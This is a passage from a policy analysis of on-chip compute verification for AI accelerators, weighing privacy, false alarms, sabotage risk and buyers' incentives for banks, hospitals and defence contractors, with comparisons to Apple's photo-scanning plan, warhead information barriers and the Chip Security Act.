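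Cankaya and colleagues doubt that rivals can agree on a trustworthy chip. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. Their system therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. However, the owner must keep all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, in case the inspector asks to have some of it checked at a secure facility. That might suit a company serving a language model from 100,000 accelerators, but a hospital would have to build a large archive of patient data to prove how it used its chips.

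Gloria Z is more optimistic about TEEs because companies already have a commercial reason to improve them. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have designed AI services to hide users' prompts even from the company running the service. To convince customers, they need to let outsiders check their software, and some of the same work could help a regulator. Gloria Z cautions that an international agreement would require defending against a hostile government, and these companies have little to gain from doing so.

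Many organisations seem willing to rely on hardware they cannot fully inspect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* cites a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. These organisations use the technology to protect their data from outsiders, so the figures do not show that they would accept it in a meter.

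A bank that buys an ordinary H100 already trusts Nvidia not to have hidden a back door in it, so a local check made by Nvidia requires only a little more trust. The objection that the checker itself cannot be trusted is stronger if another company makes it or a government helps design it.

### A new point of attack

The guarantee processor in a flexHEG can read everything that enters or leaves the accelerator, so an attacker who took control of it could read patient records or trading models. Abelson and colleagues similarly argued that scanning on phones weakens security because attackers can exploit a phone's flaws to misuse the scanner. A bank protects its servers better than most people protect their phones, but if many buyers used the same guarantee processor, one flaw would affect them all.

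A checker may also conflict with protections the buyer already has. Petrie and Aarne considered letting a separate device read the accelerator's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked this when they wrote, so Nvidia would have to make an exception for the checker. Performance counters also need care because they can reveal secrets from inside a TEE, as shown by the CounterSEVeillance attack that Gloria Z mentions.

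The best protection is to give the checker access to very little data. Checking a limit on total compute requires operation counts, not prompts or model weights, and a checker that can access only the counts cannot leak anything else. The owner can also keep the checker off the network and carry its result out separately. If the checker needs licences, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through a data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction.

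Sabotage is a danger as well as theft. An attacker who controls a device that can stop accelerators could shut down a bank's fraud detection. If the device could only issue verdicts, the worst the attacker could do is make it issue a false one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets automatically enforced rules would gain great power over the chips at very little cost. A buyer worried about sabotage therefore has good reason to accept verification but reject enforcement.

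### How often an alarm would be false

Some rules require software to judge what kind of work a chip is doing, and the software will sometimes be wrong. In the laboratory tests described earlier, a classifier mistook about 3% of non-training samples for training. At that rate, most alarms could be false if forbidden training is rare.

Suppose a regulator's checkers examine 10,000 workloads in a month across all the companies they cover, and ten are forbidden training runs (both numbers are invented). Suppose too that the checkers catch all ten and wrongly flag 3% of the rest.

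| Actual workload | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Permitted work | 300 | 9,690 | 9,990 |
| All workloads | 310 | 9,690 | 10,000 |

Only ten of the 310 alarms, or about 3%, are real. In general, if a fraction *b* of workloads breaks the rule, the checker catches a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others, then:

Share of alarms that are real = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

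With *b* = 0.001, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.03, the result is 3.2%. To reduce false alarms to about one a month, the error rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.01%.

Any alarm raised against a law-abiding company is false. A hospital running 100 workloads a month would expect three false alarms, and if the errors were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of a month without one (0.97^100). These figures apply the 3% laboratory error rate to each workload, but the tests measured samples of telemetry, so the rate for complete jobs in a working hospital could be higher or lower.

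Requiring several alarms before taking action would help if the errors were independent. Two independent checks, each with a 3% error rate, would both be wrong only 0.09% of the time. But a hospital runs the same programs every day, and if its scan-analysis software looks like training on Monday, it will probably look like training on Tuesday. Repeated alarms might show only that the classifier consistently misclassifies one program.

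A rule on total compute largely avoids this problem because the device only adds up operations and does not have to infer their purpose. The hospital group's total is about two-thirds of its limit, so the meter would have to overcount by about 50% to raise a false alarm. For a company very close to its limit, a small overcount could raise one.

### What should happen after an alarm

If an alarm leads to an inspection, the company may have to reveal the information that local verification was supposed to protect. Petrie and Aarne recognise that a developer may not want to prove its innocence by showing its real workload. They suggest that it could instead produce a harmless workload that triggers the same mistake. For example, a hospital could run its scan software on artificial images and show that the checker classifies it as training. This would prove that the checker can misclassify the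 software, but not that the software was running when the alarm occurred. Attestation could supply some of the missing evidence by recording which program the machine had loaded.

Detailed logs could also stay on site and be opened only after an incident, like the data in an aircraft's flight recorder. A log of operations and times need not contain patient data. The company and regulator could agree beforehand which parts an inspector may read, so staff do not have to negotiate access during an investigation.

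An automatic shutdown would be worse than an inspection for a hospital that uses its accelerators to read emergency scans. An appeal before enforcement would let the owner see the alarm, explain it, and ask an independent reviewer to decide. The delay would rarely matter if the alarm concerned last month's total, but it would if a regulator believed that a dangerous training run was under way. A fixed deadline for the review would be a reasonable compromise.

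Petrie and colleagues offer two further protections that could form part of the permanent minimum. Small clusters with slow outside connections could keep running even if their licences expired. Authorities could also approve specific workloads in advance, including commonly used simulations and particular AI models with safeguards. Hospitals could seek approval for their scan-analysis software, although they would probably need a new signature whenever the supplier changed it. The exemption for small clusters is simpler and would cover many hospitals.

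### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that customers uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. The comparison would take place on the customer's phone. As Apple (2021) described it, the system worked like this:

1. The phone calculated a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it. Resizing or cropping the photo would not usually change the fingerprint.
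2. It compared the fingerprint with an encrypted list of known images and attached the encrypted result to the upload. The phone itself could not tell whether there was a match.
3. Apple's servers could read the matching results only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 images.
4. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they confirmed the match, they would disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation.

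Apple's design for matching photos included several of the safeguards that governance researchers now propose for accelerators. An image could enter the match list only if organisations in at least two jurisdictions had submitted it. Every customer would receive the same software, and outside auditors could check the list. Apple found three false matches in a test of 100 million photos. It assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and set the threshold for flagging an account so that the chance of a wrong flag would be below one in a trillion.

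Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, nevertheless warned that governments could use the system for mass surveillance, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. Apple paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022, according to Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. In a 2023 letter reproduced in that article, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, agreed with many of the critics' objections. He wrote that scanning would give data thieves new ways to attack, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political or religious material.

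In *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk found that critics had few objections to the mathematics and objected mainly to how much users had to trust Apple's operators and to users' inability to detect abuse. The three researchers also found a leak that, as far as they knew, nobody had publicly discussed despite years of scrutiny. The way Apple encrypted stored images could reveal which customers had some of the listed images, even if they had too few to reach the threshold.

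Apple's plan was harder to defend than a compute check. It would have searched private photos for evidence of a serious crime and released copies of those photos once an account crossed the threshold. Customers could not have seen the result on their own phones, whereas a bank could read the compute check's result before sending it. The plan shows that local processing can fail to win over experts, but because it never took effect, it does not show how many customers would have bought a different phone.

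### How inspectors could check a nuclear warhead

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem involving much more sensitive secrets. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, describes an information barrier as technology and procedures that prevent the release of the host country's classified information while helping to assure inspectors that the country's declarations are accurate.

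The device could, for example, measure the radiation from a sealed container, calculate the amount of nuclear material and compare it with an agreed threshold. The inspector would see only whether the amount was above the threshold, just as a workload meter could report only whether total compute was below the limit.

The host and the inspector need to trust the device for different reasons. *Information barriers and authentication* gives two criteria: no classified information may reach the inspector, and the inspector must be convinced the displayed result is accurate. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever has it last could tamper with it.

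MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this conflict:

1. The two countries design the device together, and neither may include a component that the other does not understand.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home and examine in detail.
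4. Both countries test the chosen copy at the host's site and then use it to measure the warhead.

The host cannot predict which copy of the device the inspector will take home, so altering any of them is risky. The inspector never has private access to the copy that measures the warhead, so cannot hide a transmitter in it. The device must also hold no sensitive information when switched off.

Other researchers divide control of the device. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host supplies the hardware that handles secret measurements and the inspector supplies the firmware. Another system, CONFIDANTE, uses a zero-knowledge method that lets the inspector measure in real time without access to sensitive design data, according to the trade publication R&D World.

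These are mostly proposals and demonstrations, not routine practice. MacArthur and colleagues noted in 2012 that joint development had been only partly demonstrated and that the practicalities of random selection were poorly understood.

### What carries over to companies

Random selection would suit accelerators well because factories mass-produce the checkers. If 10% of a batch had altered hardware, a laboratory that tested 22 randomly chosen units would have a 90% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^22). A national sample would probably miss an attack on a single hospital, so a cautious hospital would want the laboratory to choose units from the hospital's own delivery. Detailed tests may destroy the units, which is affordable if the checker is a separate device but expensive if it is built into an accelerator.

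The two countries also have leverage that a company lacks. MacArthur and colleagues point out that either country can veto the design, and that the two take turns as host and inspector, which discourages both from abusing their position. A hospital will never inspect its regulator, and it would have no veto over a compulsory checker. To gain similar leverage, buyers would need representatives in the design process and votes on updates.

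Companies that buy accelerators are better placed than Apple's customers to detect and challenge abuse, because they can monitor a device's network traffic, hire auditors and sue over a broken contract. This weakens the comparison with Apple, but only for buyers with the staff and money to do these things. The critics' main complaint still applies to companies: a proof that the agreed check protects privacy does not help much if someone can secretly change the check.

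### The answer for each kind of buyer

Local verification would probably satisfy most banks if the rule limits total compute and the checker cannot stop the machines. IBM's mainframe customers already disclose more about how heavily they use their computers than this would reveal. Banks would still want independent tests, a say over updates and the right to audit the supplier. They would find a checker that could interrupt payments or fraud detection much harder to accept, even if it never disclosed anything. Workload labels would cause repeated false alarms at banks that run many different models.

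Healthcare firms have more to lose from the response to an alarm than from the verdict. Local verification would meet a hospital's main objections if investigators could resolve alarms without opening patient records and nobody could shut down clinical systems before an appeal. Few hospitals could examine the hardware themselves, so they would depend on laboratories or trade associations. An exemption for small clusters would suit them even better. Drug companies may be more resistant because their clusters can be much larger and an inspection prompted by a false alarm could expose research on an unannounced product.

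For contractors doing unclassified defence work, the main issue is who controls the checker. A contractor could avoid a permanent outside connection by carrying a monthly verdict out by hand. But an international version of flexHEG might require firmware that a foreign government had helped to approve, and a contractor would be reluctant to install it. Many contractors would have good reason to refuse the device unless the Department of War tested it and accepted it for systems that hold controlled information. With that approval, most of the remaining objections would concern cost and reliability.

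Local verification alone does not answer the objections for classified systems. The verdict and the number of accelerators may be secret, updates must pass security checks, and a flaw in the checker could expose the information the air gap protects. The work on warheads suggests that governments could design an acceptable device if they wanted one badly enough. A contractor could not make that decision alone, and a government would find it much easier to exempt these systems or check them with its own cleared staff.

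## When an objection becomes a refusal to buy

Contractors with classified networks have good reasons to object to a meter, even one that releases only a verdict. Whether they or any other buyers would refuse the chip also depends on their alternatives, so the fourth premise of the argument for refusal is that the buyer has a better permitted option.

### A condition for refusal

Suppose a metered accelerator is worth *V* to a buyer after its price and running costs. The meter brings an expected disclosure loss *D*, which is the chance that the measurements cause harm multiplied by the size of the harm. It also has an approval cost *A*, which covers security reviews, contract negotiations and changes to the network. If the best permitted alternative is worth *B*, the buyer refuses the metered chip when:

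*V* − *D* − *A* < *B*

Equivalently, *D* + *A* is greater than *V* − *B*, the metered chip's advantage over the next best choice. A mild objection can therefore stop a sale if an almost identical chip without a meter is available, while a buyer with no close alternative may buy the metered chip despite a serious objection.

The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, cover four years of use, and assume that nobody sells an unmetered version of the same chip.

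| | Bank | Classified programme |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the metered accelerators (*V*) | 20 | 50 |
| Expected disclosure loss (*D*) | 0.3 (1% chance of losing 30) | 40 (2% chance of losing 2,000) |
| Approval cost (*A*) | 0.7 | 15 |
| Value after these costs | 19 | −5 |
| Best alternative (*B*) | 15 (another supplier's chips) | 20 (older chips) |
| Decision | Buys | Refuses |

The bank buys the metered chips because they are worth considerably more to it than the other supplier's. If the meter sent out a detailed time series, the chance of harm might rise to 5% and the approval cost might double, but the chips would still be worth $17.1 million to the bank. At the original approval cost, the chance of harm would have to exceed about 14% before the bank preferred the other supplier. But if the vendor offered the same chip without a meter for an extra $0.5 million in total, the bank would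 refuse the meter and still buy from the vendor, because the unmetered version would be worth $19.5 million to it.

Suppose local verification cut the classified programme's chance of harm from 2% to 0.2%. The metered chips would then be worth $31 million, more than the older ones. But if the programme could get an exemption by spending $2 million on the application, it would do that instead, because it would then have the new chips without the meter, worth $48 million.

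Real decisions don't always follow this calculation. Nobody can estimate the loss from a compromised secret programme with much confidence, and officials may decline to authorise the metered chip, which would make it worthless to the programme. In a bank, the security officer who approves a meter may take the blame for a leak, while another department benefits from the faster chips, so the bank might refuse a meter that the calculation favours.

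### Alternatives to a metered chip

A bank that already owns H100s could keep using them. A metering rule for new chips would not apply to them, and a fraud-detection model that runs well on them today should run equally well next year. This option becomes less useful as chips fail, the vendor ends support and newer models need more memory than the chips have. It also might not avoid metering. Petrie thought the H100 probably had the security features needed for offline licensing, so a vendor might be able to add a meter through a firmware update. An owner could decline the update, but might then miss any security fixes included in it.

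A buyer could also switch to a different supplier. AMD sells accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, and Google and Amazon rent out their own designs. The main obstacle is that software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, does not run directly on other companies' chips. A standard model built with a popular tool such as PyTorch may need only modest changes, but custom code for a bank's trading system or a weapons simulation may need rewriting. The bank would then have to test the results again before relying on them. A hospital may have no choice, because the company that sells its scan-analysis software decides which chips to support.

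Changing supplier helps a buyer who objects to metering only if the new supplier's chips have no meter. If Nvidia alone imposed metering, its rivals could advertise unmetered chips. But a law requiring metering would probably cover every supplier in the market.

When a bank rents accelerators instead of buying them, the meter is in the cloud provider's building. Renting might still help keep the bank's usage confidential if the provider reported one total for hundreds of customers, since nobody could pick out the bank's share from that total. A rule that required a separate figure for each customer would remove that advantage. Classified programmes can rent only from clouds that the government has authorised for their level of secrecy.

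Buyers can also wait for others to find the flaws in the first version. In the example, waiting a year would cost the bank about $5 million, a quarter of the chips' value, while the meter would cost it $1 million. Waiting makes more sense for the classified programme. To a vendor, a long delay may look much like a refusal, because a security review that never finishes produces no sale.

Buyers do best if they can get an exemption. Classified programmes have the strongest case for one, because the government that would impose the meter is also their customer. Hospitals might qualify under an exemption for small clusters.

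### Limits on buying Chinese chips

US defence contractors can hardly use Chinese accelerators, the obvious products outside the reach of an American metering rule. A 2018 law stops federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on Huawei's telecommunications equipment, and a contractor would take a serious risk by arguing that a Huawei AI server fell outside the ban. From December 2027, another law will restrict federal purchases of electronics containing chips from SMIC, the main manufacturer of Huawei's recent accelerators.

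Congress may add to these restrictions. The defence bill the House passed on 22 July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese silicon carbide semiconductors, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Silicon carbide is common in power electronics, not AI accelerators, so the ban would not itself affect this choice.

American banks and hospitals face fewer purchasing bans, but in May 2025 BIS, the agency that administers US export rules, warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could breach those rules. A regulated firm is unlikely to accept that legal risk to avoid reporting a monthly compute total.

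Chinese chips may also be much slower. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) quotes an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. FDD Action campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has a reason to choose a striking estimate. Even a smaller gap would make switching expensive for a company that trains large models, though it would matter less to a hospital that analyzes its scans on one GPU.

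These limits leave American buyers with older chips, other American suppliers and exemptions as their main alternatives. A foreign bank or ministry may have more options, and most industry predictions that buyers will refuse concern foreign customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a public debate about refusing to buy concerns the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling. It would require exported AI accelerators to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them to a country such as China. The bill is about location, not workloads, but its first version told the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" among other possible additions (*Chip Security Act 2025*, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, 2025).

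In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's lead sponsors, offered a revised version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) dropped the reference to workloads and made several other changes.

| Subject | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of location | A location check on every exported chip | Site audits, signed company statements, location signals or another method that Commerce accepts |
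| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Workload verification | Commerce must study it, and require it if it finds it appropriate | Not named, but Commerce may study any other method of preventing misuse |
| Interference with chips | Commerce must study ways to modify illegally acquired chips | No instruction to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip |
| Confidentiality | A priority when adding further mechanisms | A priority, along with cybersecurity |

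Under the amendment, the requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, so an American hospital with no chips abroad would have nothing to refuse. An American bank with accelerators in Frankfurt might be able to use signed statements that it still controlled them, if Commerce accepted its procedures.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. American Compass, a conservative think tank, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the act, and joined two other groups in asking House leaders to include it in the final text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,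 signalled support for a group of chip-export bills that committee members want in the defence package. The two chambers still have to agree on a text.

Official cost estimates show little about the burden on buyers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031. It did not count conditions attached to export licences as mandates on private companies, so its estimate excludes what a customer might spend to approve a new security mechanism.

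### Predictions from companies with something to sell

In July 2025, seven trade associations wrote to the committee's leaders to oppose the original bill. They argued that nobody had tested the location checks at global scale, and that the government's standards institute, NIST, should study them first. They also pointed out that many data centres have intermittent internet connections or none, which would prevent a remote check from locating the chips. The associations warned of a loss of trust in American technology, but did not claim that owners of air-gapped sites would stop buying chips. Under the 2026 amendment, an auditor could visit such a site and count the chips.

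The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which signed that letter and represents Nvidia and AMD among others, repeated its opposition in March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could damage global trust in American chips. SIA members would have to build and support the mechanisms, and would lose revenue if customers left.

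The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members sell hardware, software and cloud services, came closest to making the argument about confidential buyers. Its statement, which DQIndia published as *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* shortly before the committee vote, objected to the mention of workload verification. ITI predicted that even alluding to it would worsen privacy concerns among governments and companies in friendly countries, and that Chinese suppliers would advertise their chips as free of tracking.

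ITI had some evidence that distrust affects purchases. It noted that some countries were looking to replace American software with open-source products and that others had gone ahead with bans on government use of some of it. But a ministry can install a free office program more easily than it can replace thousands of advanced accelerators. ITI named no customer that had threatened to reject a chip over workload reporting and gave no estimate of lost sales. It also accepted that companies could have valid commercial reasons to verify location, so its main objection was to a government mandate.

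The amendment partly addresses the prediction about Chinese chips. Commerce would assess foreign competition every year and could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that a waiver served national security, and that existing export powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Evidence of lost customers could therefore change how Commerce applied the law.

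Supporters of the bill predict the opposite. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported for NBC News on an 18 June letter to congressional leaders from six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. The companies argued that better verification would bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. One of them, GeoComply, sells services that check where online customers are, and could gain business if location checks became compulsory. The letter's forecast therefore needs as much caution as the chipmakers' forecast of lower sales.

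### What Nvidia reportedly told a congressman

In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, another of the bill's lead sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, despite the industry's technical doubts. By his account, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," but they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported his comments in a summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

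Foster wants the bill to pass, so he has a reason to present it as feasible. His account is plausible because Nvidia later chose Fleet Intelligence to verify the location of neoclouds' chips. But his account covers only what Nvidia can build, so it is not evidence of what Nvidia's customers would accept.

Nvidia has commercial reasons to resist export restrictions and to show that it can prevent smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* described the company's campaign to sell more chips to China. On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A monitoring tool that reassures Congress could help Nvidia keep selling abroad, even if some customers dislike it.

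### A reseller's response to Fleet Intelligence

The clearest reaction from Nvidia's sales network came from Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a hub in Malaysia. On the day Nvidia announced the neocloud requirement, he told Martin that if promising to implement Fleet Intelligence would help customers get approval for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

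He was less happy about the export rules announced earlier that month. He said that honest customers in Malaysia that had already passed background checks now faced additional compliance requirements, and that he did not yet know whether these would slow business. He still supported additional safeguards if they got the chips to the right people.

The refusal condition explains his answer. If his customers cannot get approval, the company loses the sale, so its best alternative may be worth very little. Any readings would mostly describe its customers' work, so the company can gain the whole benefit of approval while they bear most of the loss from disclosure.

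Rudometkin's answer is good evidence that a reseller will tolerate monitoring to gain access to chips, but one conditional promise cannot show what banks or hospitals would do. An American bank buying chips for its own data centre needs no export licence, so installing Fleet Intelligence would not give it access to chips it couldn't already buy, and the readings would describe its own business. A neocloud's tenants have different incentives again, and might move their work elsewhere if the provider accepted the tool.

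A buyer's willingness to prove location is also an imperfect guide to its willingness to report workloads. A bank's data centre may already have a public address, so confirming that its chips are there reveals almost nothing, while a record of when the bank trains its models could reveal much more. For a secret defence site, however, the location may be more sensitive than a rounded compute total.

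### Leaving the market or bargaining for another version

The changes to the Chip Security Act suggest that objections to a mandate often lead to bargaining. The amendment offers alternatives to remote location checks, gives companies more time and no longer names workload verification. Opponents had pressed for a more cautious approach, but the texts do not show which lobbyists, officials or members of Congress caused each change. Rehman (2026), who wants a stricter law and says she has no legal experience, assumed in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that industry pressure had lengthened the deadlines.

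Buyers have bargained this way before, as the Dutch government did with Microsoft. A large bank could ask for a chip that reports only a yearly total, lets the bank read each message before it is sent, and cannot stop the bank's work. A defence contractor might ask the Department of War to approve a separate version for isolated networks. Smaller hospitals would probably have to negotiate through an association or a cloud provider.

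A vendor would have to decide whether a separate version was worth making. If it cost $30 million to develop and certify, and the vendor earned $20,000 on each accelerator (both figures are invented), the vendor would recover the cost after 1,500 sales that it would otherwise have lost. A few large banks might together buy that many, but a hospital group that wants 64 would have little influence alone.

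Buyers are most likely to leave a vendor when it insists on detailed outbound reporting, it will not negotiate, and a rival sells a comparable unmetered chip that runs the same software. American buyers would rarely face all three conditions today, though better software for other suppliers' chips could change that. Classified programmes might refuse the standard metered product even without a rival chip to buy, but they would probably keep their older machines while they sought an exemption.

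Under a legal mandate, buyers would negotiate with the government instead of the vendor. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That bill would be closer than the Chip Security Act to the licensing designs proposed for metering. It is unclear whether it would apply to chips inside the United States. If it did, its terms would directly affect American banks and hospitals.
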